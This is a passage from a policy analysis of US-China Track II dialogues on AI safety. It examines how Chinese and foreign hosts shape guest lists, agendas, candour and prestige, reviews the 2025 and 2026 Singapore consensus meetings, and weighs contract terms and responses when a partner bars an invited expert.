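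A Chinese host can shape the American guest list without vetoing anyone, by choosing which American group to work with. If it agrees to work with Brookings and turns down a more hostile think tank, it excludes most of the people that think tank would have brought. CISS has not published a list of the groups it has turned down, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

The choice of Chinese guests also affects the agenda. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) thought that the predominance of foreign policy and military experts kept the discussion on geopolitics and national security and away from technical safety. The AI team at Sun's own centre, CISS, consists mainly of such experts. Xu and Sun also expected academic experts to concentrate on technical work rather than discuss existential risks in an "alarmist" way. But the IDAIS scientists' statements contain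 some of the strongest warnings from any of these dialogues.

### Chinese complaints about the American side

Chinese participants have long had complaints of their own. In 2011 Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, explained why nuclear dialogues were stuck. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2011), he said that American analysts discounted China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and that Chinese participants resented this suspicion and blamed it on "hegemonic arrogance".

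Liu Chong, a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, had a similar complaint after Track II nuclear talks resumed in person following the pandemic. According to Yuan's summary in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, the Americans seemed unwilling to accept that both countries need to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In Liu's view, the Americans take for granted that "strategic stability," a neutral-sounding topic, means the current balance of power must not change.

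Jian argued, from impressions rather than a count, that American experts who are relatively neutral about China now publish fewer commentaries in influential media, while hawks publish more. If Jian is right, a Chinese organizer who picks American guests from the opinion pages will also get an unrepresentative group.

American politics can also keep Chinese guests away. The Hoover chapter describes how the head of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was due to speak in Washington in May 2018. Senator Marco Rubio publicly asked why the organizers had not disclosed the speaker's role in a body linked to the Communist Party's United Front Work Department. After an article about Rubio's letter, the speaker did not appear. The host had planned to mention the affiliation at the event. Kennedy adds that American border officials have repeatedly interrogated Chinese scholars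 and students on arrival. Someone who expects that treatment may decline an invitation even if no organizer has tried to keep them away.

Brian Wong, a commentator on US-China relations, concluded in China Focus' *Trying Times for Track II Diplomacy* that pressure from both governments had made it very difficult for these dialogues to stay independent. He wrote this in 2022, when China's pandemic rules still made travel hard, but the political pressures he described have outlasted those rules.

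### Illustration: 30% of experts, 80% of the room

Suppose 30% of a country's AI experts believe that humans could lose control of AI within ten years, but 80% of the people in the host's network believe it. If the host invites ten people from its network, on average eight will hold this view, and there is an 88% chance that at least seven will. If the ten were picked at random from all the country's experts, that chance would be about 1%.

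A foreign participant who hears eight out of ten guests say they are worried learns almost nothing about how common that view is among the country's experts. If the host invites people from its own network, and 80% of that network is worried, about eight in ten guests will be worried whether the national figure is 10% or 60%. Inviting 40 people instead of ten would only bring the share closer to 80%, the network's figure. The participant does learn what a well-connected group thinks, which could matter a great deal if officials listen to that group.

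Many of the dialogues draw on the same network. For Kennedy's volume, Qi Haotian of Peking University mapped AI exchanges between Chinese and American institutions from 2013 to 2023. CISS had the most connections, 33, compared with 21 for Brookings. On a measure of how much others depend on an institution as a go-between, CISS scored more than twice as high as any other. BAAI scored close to zero, though the data end before it hosted IDAIS.

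Qi belongs to the CISS dialogue team. The map shows who attended events together but not what they think. It suggests that relying on CISS, like relying on Concordia AI, carries the risk that a foreign group will keep meeting the same circle of people.

### Would a foreign organizer choose better alone?

A foreign organizer acting alone would probably be no less biased, though in a different way. Deborah Seligsohn, an American political scientist who studies climate policy, explains in Kennedy's volume that she finds people to interview in China by asking her contacts for introductions. They often have to introduce her to someone else who can arrange the meeting. She can't choose companies or cities by criteria set in advance, because access depends on whom her contacts know. One summer, her contacts led her to a smaller city she had not considered, where the interviews were especially good.

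An AI safety organizer without a Chinese partner would similarly have to start with people it already knew, who are likely to speak English, publish in foreign journals and attend international conferences. It could easily miss an engineer who writes only in Chinese, or an official's trusted adviser who avoids foreigners.

Foreigners can also misjudge who has influence. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie gives the example of a Chinese organization that seems to play a key role in a policy but is only the best at promoting decisions made elsewhere. A Chinese scholar would know this and could suggest someone closer to the decision. But a host could also use that knowledge to steer foreigners towards its friends.

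The first IDAIS meeting, which had no Chinese host, drew far fewer Chinese signatories than the Beijing meeting. Two of the founders work in China, so even that short list was not chosen entirely from abroad.

Doing without a Chinese host also doesn't end official selection, since Chinese employers and sometimes the government still decide who may travel. But the organizer understands its own list better, because it knows how it found each person and can see, for example, if everyone came through the same two professors. With a partner's list, it may have to guess how people were chosen.

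### How much candour is lost?

Chinese guests at a dialogue often speak in front of colleagues who could report what they say. The Hoover interviewees thought this made the guests stick to talking points, and that the problem had worsened under Xi. One had moved away from Track II because China had little to offer "beyond the Xi Catechism". Another had heard from a Chinese scholar that someone writes a report after every meeting with an American expert.

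The Hoover chapter lists Wang Jisi of Peking University and Fu Ying among the leading Chinese organizers. In Kennedy's volume, Wang acknowledges that changes in official ideology may limit how far Chinese scholars can evaluate Beijing's foreign policy, especially towards the United States.

The Americans hold back too. One told Hoover that polemics get your visa cut off and that "China's greatest power is the power of visa control". Another said there was a tacit understanding that nobody is very critical of China in public meetings. Two of the 17 said they did not censor themselves. The pressure grows if the foreign side depends on a co-host for next year's invitation, but an analyst who needs a visa would feel it even without a co-host.

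The nuclear dialogue shows that candour can grow even with hosts close to the state. Santoro (2022) recalled in *US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that in the early rounds the Chinese participants brought prepared talking points and the discussion often drifted to the news of the day. After three to five years, regular Chinese participants began to tell the Americans which subjects were being debated in Beijing. From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegation openly disagreed with each other.

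Officers from China's missile forces also joined gradually. They did not attend the first few meetings, then sat silently along the back wall, and eventually joined the table and presented papers. One of the Chinese hosts had ties to the military, which may have helped bring them in. A more independent host might have allowed freer conversation but would have had trouble getting serving officers to attend.

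These gains did not last. The Chinese side was unable to hold its Beijing rounds in 2018 and 2019 and sent less senior people to the last sessions in Hawaii. No missile officers came to the final one. This fits what the Hoover analysts described at about the same time. The two accounts differ mostly because one covers 15 years and the other focuses on the end of that period.

Santoro and Gromoll also considered whether the Americans had given away more than they received. China got far more information than the United States did, but most of it was already public, while what the Americans got was harder to find elsewhere. They judged the exchange worthwhile for both sides, though as long-time participants they were likely to see it favorably.

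Later reports are more encouraging, though they also come from organizers. At their 2023 conferences, Kennedy and his Chinese co-organizer, Yu Tiejun, found as many differences of opinion within each side as between the two sides. NTI (2026) reports that discussions on preventing accidental nuclear use were analytically deeper after a year, and that participants wanted to add emerging technologies and raise the dialogue to Track 1.5.

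If the AI dialogues followed the nuclear timetable, the CISS-Brookings rounds would have become noticeably franker between late 2022 and late 2024. Outsiders can't check this from public events such as the 2025 Brookings webinar. Concordia AI's one-off workshops give participants much less time to get to know each other. IDAIS is in between, because its hosts change but its founders and many of its scientists return.

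Governments also have less reason to prevent frank remarks that they can disown. One participant said that Track II talks give governments total deniability, according to The Next Web's *US and China reportedly plan a fresh round of AI talks* (August 2026).

### What does the host do with the prestige?

Well-known foreign guests make a Chinese host look important, whatever the dialogue achieves. In one story in the Hoover chapter, a Chinese think-tank director said he had received a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars from his university's party secretary for bringing a prestigious group of Western China experts to China. The interviewers heard this second-hand, and it may have been exaggerated in the retelling.

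The incentive comes from public policy. Jargad notes that the 2015 directive on Chinese think tanks called for institutions that were "influential and internationally prestigious". A dialogue with a famous American partner is an obvious way to show progress towards that goal. Beijing Review (2023), a state magazine, praised CISS and two other Chinese think tanks for a surge in activity over the previous two years and credited them with leading exchanges with American partners.

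State media can also present a meeting as a diplomatic success. When the Communist Party's International Liaison Department held an online Track 1.5 dialogue with the Asia Society, the state news agency Xinhua called the exchange "candid and constructive", as Cai reported in the South China Morning Post. The Asia Society knew the risks, having co-published the Hoover report. It evidently thought the conversation was worth having despite the publicity.

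Foreign co-hosts also gain prestige. Brookings and SAIF can tell their funders that they have access to senior Chinese experts, and an American scholar with good contacts in Beijing is more useful to Washington. But the exchange is sometimes uneven. One American think tank had hoped to hold annual conferences with senior officials at its centre at Tsinghua. According to the Hoover chapter, the Chinese side demanded senior American officials but did not bring Chinese officials of the same rank.

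The downside depends on how the host uses its new standing. If Andrew Yao can point to Turing Award winners who share his fears, Chinese officials may take AI safety more seriously, which is what the foreign scientists want. But BAAI used its safety dialogues to defend itself against the American accusation that it supported the Chinese military. The scientists who met at its invitation in 2024 had not examined whether it did, so their attendance is not evidence either way.

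The Hoover paper judged that Chinese projects with American think tanks had little effect on the American debate about China. It also pointed out that Chinese institutions want these partnerships partly for the legitimacy they bring, and that this gives the American side leverage. For example, a host that has promised its university famous visitors has a strong reason to compromise if they threaten not to come.

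## Which arrangements limit the cost?

A foreign organizer probably keeps the most control if each side picks its own team and they meet in a third country. The Chinese partner then has no formal say over the foreign guests, and no Chinese authority has to approve the event. But some Chinese experts may not get permission to travel, and the foreign side still can't choose who comes from China. Written terms can protect a few topics and guests, though some of the most useful ones have no public precedent.

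### Five ways to divide control

Some arrangements determine who invites the guests and others determine where they meet, so organizers can combine them. CISS and Brookings, for example, seem to choose their own teams and usually meet in a third country. A government can still refuse a visa or permission to travel under any of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can block a topic | Who can block a person | Chinese attendance | When it fails |
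|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side picks its own team | Either partner | Each side, for its own team | Usually good, because the Chinese partner invites its own people | One team lacks the right expertise |
| Both approve one list | Either partner | Either partner, for both teams | Good for people the partner likes, poor for others | A partner objects to outspoken guests |
| A third party invites individuals | The third party | The third party and the guest's employer | Depends on its contacts in China | Employers say no, or the meeting is in China and needs a legal partner |
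| Hosting alternates | Mainly the current host | Mainly the current host and its government | Higher in China than abroad | One side cannot hold its round |
| A third country hosts | The host and any co-conveners | The host and the guest's employer | Easier for academics than for company staff | Beijing refuses exit permission, or the host narrows the agenda |

Letting each side choose its own team protects the foreign guest list but not the Chinese one. If the Chinese partner sends mostly retired diplomats to a meeting on technical safety, the foreign side can complain but can't invite replacements. The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing on the expertise each team needs before either names anyone.

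Joint approval, though it looks fairer, lets the Chinese partner veto foreign guests. In return, the foreign partner can veto Chinese guests, which is of little use to an organizer who wants to meet more Chinese experts. No AI dialogue appears to have published a rule that both partners must approve every guest, but the US think tank in the Hoover chapter that was advised to leave out a China specialist was in effect working under one.

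A third-party organizer can invite a junior engineer whom no Chinese partner would suggest. Among the AI dialogues, the IDAIS meeting in Venice comes closest to this arrangement, though an organizer without Chinese founders would probably have attracted fewer Chinese experts.

When the partners alternate as hosts, each takes the lead in turn, and a topic too sensitive for Beijing can wait for the next round abroad. The long-running nuclear dialogue between Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii, and the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies met both in Beijing and abroad. About 80 Chinese and American experts, officials, officers and observers attended its 11th round in Beijing, according to Pacific Forum's *A Realistic Way Forward for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship*. But the Chinese side later failed to hold its Beijing rounds two years in a row.

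Foreign guests may also choose to stay away from Beijing. The New Indian Express reported that Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan in June 2026. Washington says China is holding him improperly, while Beijing says it suspects him of breaking Chinese law. A scholar who reads about such cases may decline even a sincere invitation.

### What the 2023 advice is based on

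Guest and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, wrote their guide for organizers when few AI safety dialogues had taken place. They drew on the Pugwash conferences, the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, and a series of AI ethics workshops that began in 2019. They also used two handbooks on Track II diplomacy, which mostly deal with violent conflicts, and their own judgement, though they acknowledged having limited experience with safety dialogues. One of them, Fynn Heide, later co-founded SAIF.

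They recommend a comfortable, relatively neutral venue that participants can easily reach, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Visa problems sometimes kept scientists away from Pugwash meetings. The advice predates the exit controls of 2026, which can make a neutral city harder to reach for a Chinese engineer than for the other participants.

Founders Pledge wants the money for dialogues to come from funders without a strong political leaning. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as sympathetic to communism. Founders Pledge would ideally use funders from neutral countries, and suggests that several funders together may arouse less suspicion than one.

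Having several funders also protects a dialogue if one of them withdraws. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the nuclear dialogue stalled after the Trump administration withdrew funding in 2019. The dispute over official talks also played a part, but a main funder can effectively stop a dialogue by withdrawing.

Guest and colleagues suggest using the Chatham House Rule and, in some cases, keeping some or all participants' names from the public. They don't think organizers could or should hide the names from governments. Publishing only some names is a reasonable compromise, and CISS does this with its AI team.

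They generally favour inviting people from third countries, because this may make the meeting feel less like a contest between Washington and Beijing. But many countries with leading AI experts are American allies. Of the ten countries that produced the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear US ally. An organizer who adds British, Canadian and Japanese experts for balance may leave the Chinese guests feeling outnumbered.

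The advice is sensible, but Guest and colleagues did not compare dialogues that followed it with dialogues that did not. They also give little guidance on how two conveners should share power. Their best practices do not include reserved places, a right to add topics, or conditions for withdrawal.

### Singapore's 2025 conference

Singapore has tried the third-country model on a larger scale than any of the dialogues discussed so far. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organized a one-day meeting on AI safety research on 26 April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including officials from Singapore, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers. Because officials took part, the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track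 II, although the list of contributors includes nobody from a Chinese ministry or the US federal government.

The meeting produced a report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It names 113 people, 15 of whom (13%) worked at institutions in mainland China: eight at Tsinghua, two each at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, and one at BAAI. The BAAI researcher took part a month after the United States put BAAI on its trade blacklist.

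The American participants included academics from Berkeley, MIT and Stanford. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were also represented, but no Chinese AI company was. This left American developers with no Chinese counterparts to talk to, although academics from the two countries could exchange views.

An eight-member committee, including Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, wrote the first draft. Participants commented on it over several rounds, in writing and in person, and the final text was meant to reflect broad agreement. None of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for a Chinese institution. Chinese experts therefore had real influence over the text, but less control over its wording than a co-convener who must approve every sentence.

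The report sorts research priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling AI after release. It covers loss of control and technical red lines. It argues that rivals can share some safety research without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information.

However, it leaves out research on AI policy. The sessions in the Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) follow the same three areas, so a participant who wanted to discuss a treaty would have had to do so outside the sessions. Singapore's organizers set these limits without a Chinese co-host. A third-country host also has its own interests. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo called hosting such a dialogue an honour and a privilege. A government that values this role will probably avoid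 subjects that might offend Washington or Beijing.

Chinese institutions had a larger role in the second meeting, which IMDA held on 17–19 May 2026. They supplied five of the 14 steering committee members listed in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. One of the three lead writers and two of the seven secretariat members came from Concordia AI. Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Ant Group and RealAI each had one contributor.

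This suggests that a third country can attract Chinese companies even though some of their leading staff now need permission to travel. But the list doesn't show who travelled to Singapore, and some contributors may already work there. The meeting also came before the exit rules of September 2026. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that Beijing had stopped some senior AI engineers from travelling because it feared that Western companies would poach them. A conference with many attendees from American AI companies is unlikely to ease that fear.

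### Terms to settle in advance

A foreign non-profit that files an event in mainland China must have a written agreement with its Chinese partner anyway, so the two can add terms on control to it. In the list below, "used" marks an arrangement with a public example from a US-China dialogue, and "proposed" marks one that seems to have none.

- Reserved places (proposed): Each partner fills half the places, and if a guest drops out, the same side chooses the replacement. The foreign side may gain more by reserving places for types of expertise, such as eight of 20 Chinese places for technical researchers. A related idea is to match the two teams by rank, which Founders Pledge notes that a RAND report recommended.
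- A right to add one topic (partly used): CISS and Brookings take turns proposing crisis scenarios, but neither is known to have a right to put a topic on the agenda against the other's wishes.
- Separate summaries (used, but not as a fallback): CISS and Brookings publish their own results as a matter of course. Santoro and Gromoll also published an American assessment of the nuclear dialogue. A fallback clause would let each side do this if they cannot agree on a joint text.
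- Disclosure (used for funding, mostly proposed for selection): Pacific Forum named the US defence bodies that supported its Beijing round, and Brookings names its donors. The 2026 Singapore report lists its steering committee and secretariat, but its contributor list doesn't show who chose the contributors.
- Conditions for withdrawal (proposed): The partners agree which changes would allow either of them to pull out, who then pays the bills and what they will say in public.

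The right to add a topic matters because the foreign side would use it for a topic that it cares about and expects its Chinese partner to refuse. If the partner has the same right, both sides' main complaints stay on the agenda.

Officials can still reject the added topic if the meeting is in China, so it helps to have several acceptable alternatives ready. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists some that are unlikely to reveal sensitive information, such as lessons from safety testing and possible red lines. The list does not cover the most contentious subjects, so it is more useful for filling an agenda than for deciding which topics to insist on.

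Separate summaries also need a rule. Each side could show the other its draft a week before publication, and the other side could correct factual errors but not veto the text. Both would still follow the Chatham House Rule, because otherwise a Chinese participant's employer might recognize the participant's remark in an American summary.

Withdrawal terms are the hardest to write. A clause that lets either side withdraw if the other "acts in bad faith" would only start an argument about what counts as bad faith. A clause that applies when a partner removes a confirmed guest because of their views is clearer, though the partner may not give the real reason for the removal. The foreign organizer should also leave out any condition it would not act on, because a partner that sees one condition go unenforced will soon notice that it can ignore the rest.

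### Example: one expert cannot attend

Three weeks before the Beijing meeting of 20 Chinese and 20 foreign guests, the Chinese partner tells the foreign organizer that one of the foreign experts, who writes critically about the Chinese military's use of AI, "cannot attend". The organizer first has to find out why. The visa may be late, the partner may have left the expert's name off its application, or someone may object to their views.

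Accepting the decision preserves the meeting for the other 39 people and the relationship with the partner. But the meeting loses the expert's knowledge, and accepting shows that an objection shortly before the meeting works. To limit the damage, the organizer can ask the expert to suggest a replacement who would raise the same points, insist on keeping the session on military AI, and state in its summary that one invited guest could not take part.

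Moving the meeting to Singapore would let the expert attend, but it could lose more guests than it gains. If three of the six Chinese company researchers and two of the 14 academics can't get permission to travel in time, the organizer gains one person and loses five. The organizer would also pay twice for some rooms and flights, and Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000. Moving makes more sense for the next round, when everyone has months to apply.

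Inviting the expert online works well if the only problem is a late visa, because the other guests can still hear the argument and reply to it. But the expert misses the dinners, and Founders Pledge warns that video calls are easier to eavesdrop on. Moving the expert online may not help at all if someone objects to the expert's views. At Tsinghua, for example, the partner would probably still have to get the expert approved for an online session.

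Cancelling preserves the principle that the foreign side chooses its own guests, and it makes future warnings more believable. It also punishes 39 people who did nothing wrong, including Chinese scientists who may have taken some risk by accepting. Cancelling a new dialogue loses less than cancelling one like the nuclear talks, where the two sides had spent years building up "rules of engagement" (Santoro 2022).

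If the problem is the expert's visa, the obvious answer is to invite the expert to take part online. If the partner objects to the expert's views, the organizer should probably go ahead with a replacement it chooses itself, provided the expert agrees, and hold the next round outside China. The organizer has good reason to cancel if the partner insists on choosing the replacement, removes a second critic or drops the session the expert was due to speak at, because the partner would then be deciding what the foreign side may say.

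If the excluded expert is Chinese, their employer may have refused permission, in which case moving the meeting abroad would not help. A public protest could also get the expert into trouble. The organizer should ask the expert privately what they want, if it can do so safely, before acting on their behalf.
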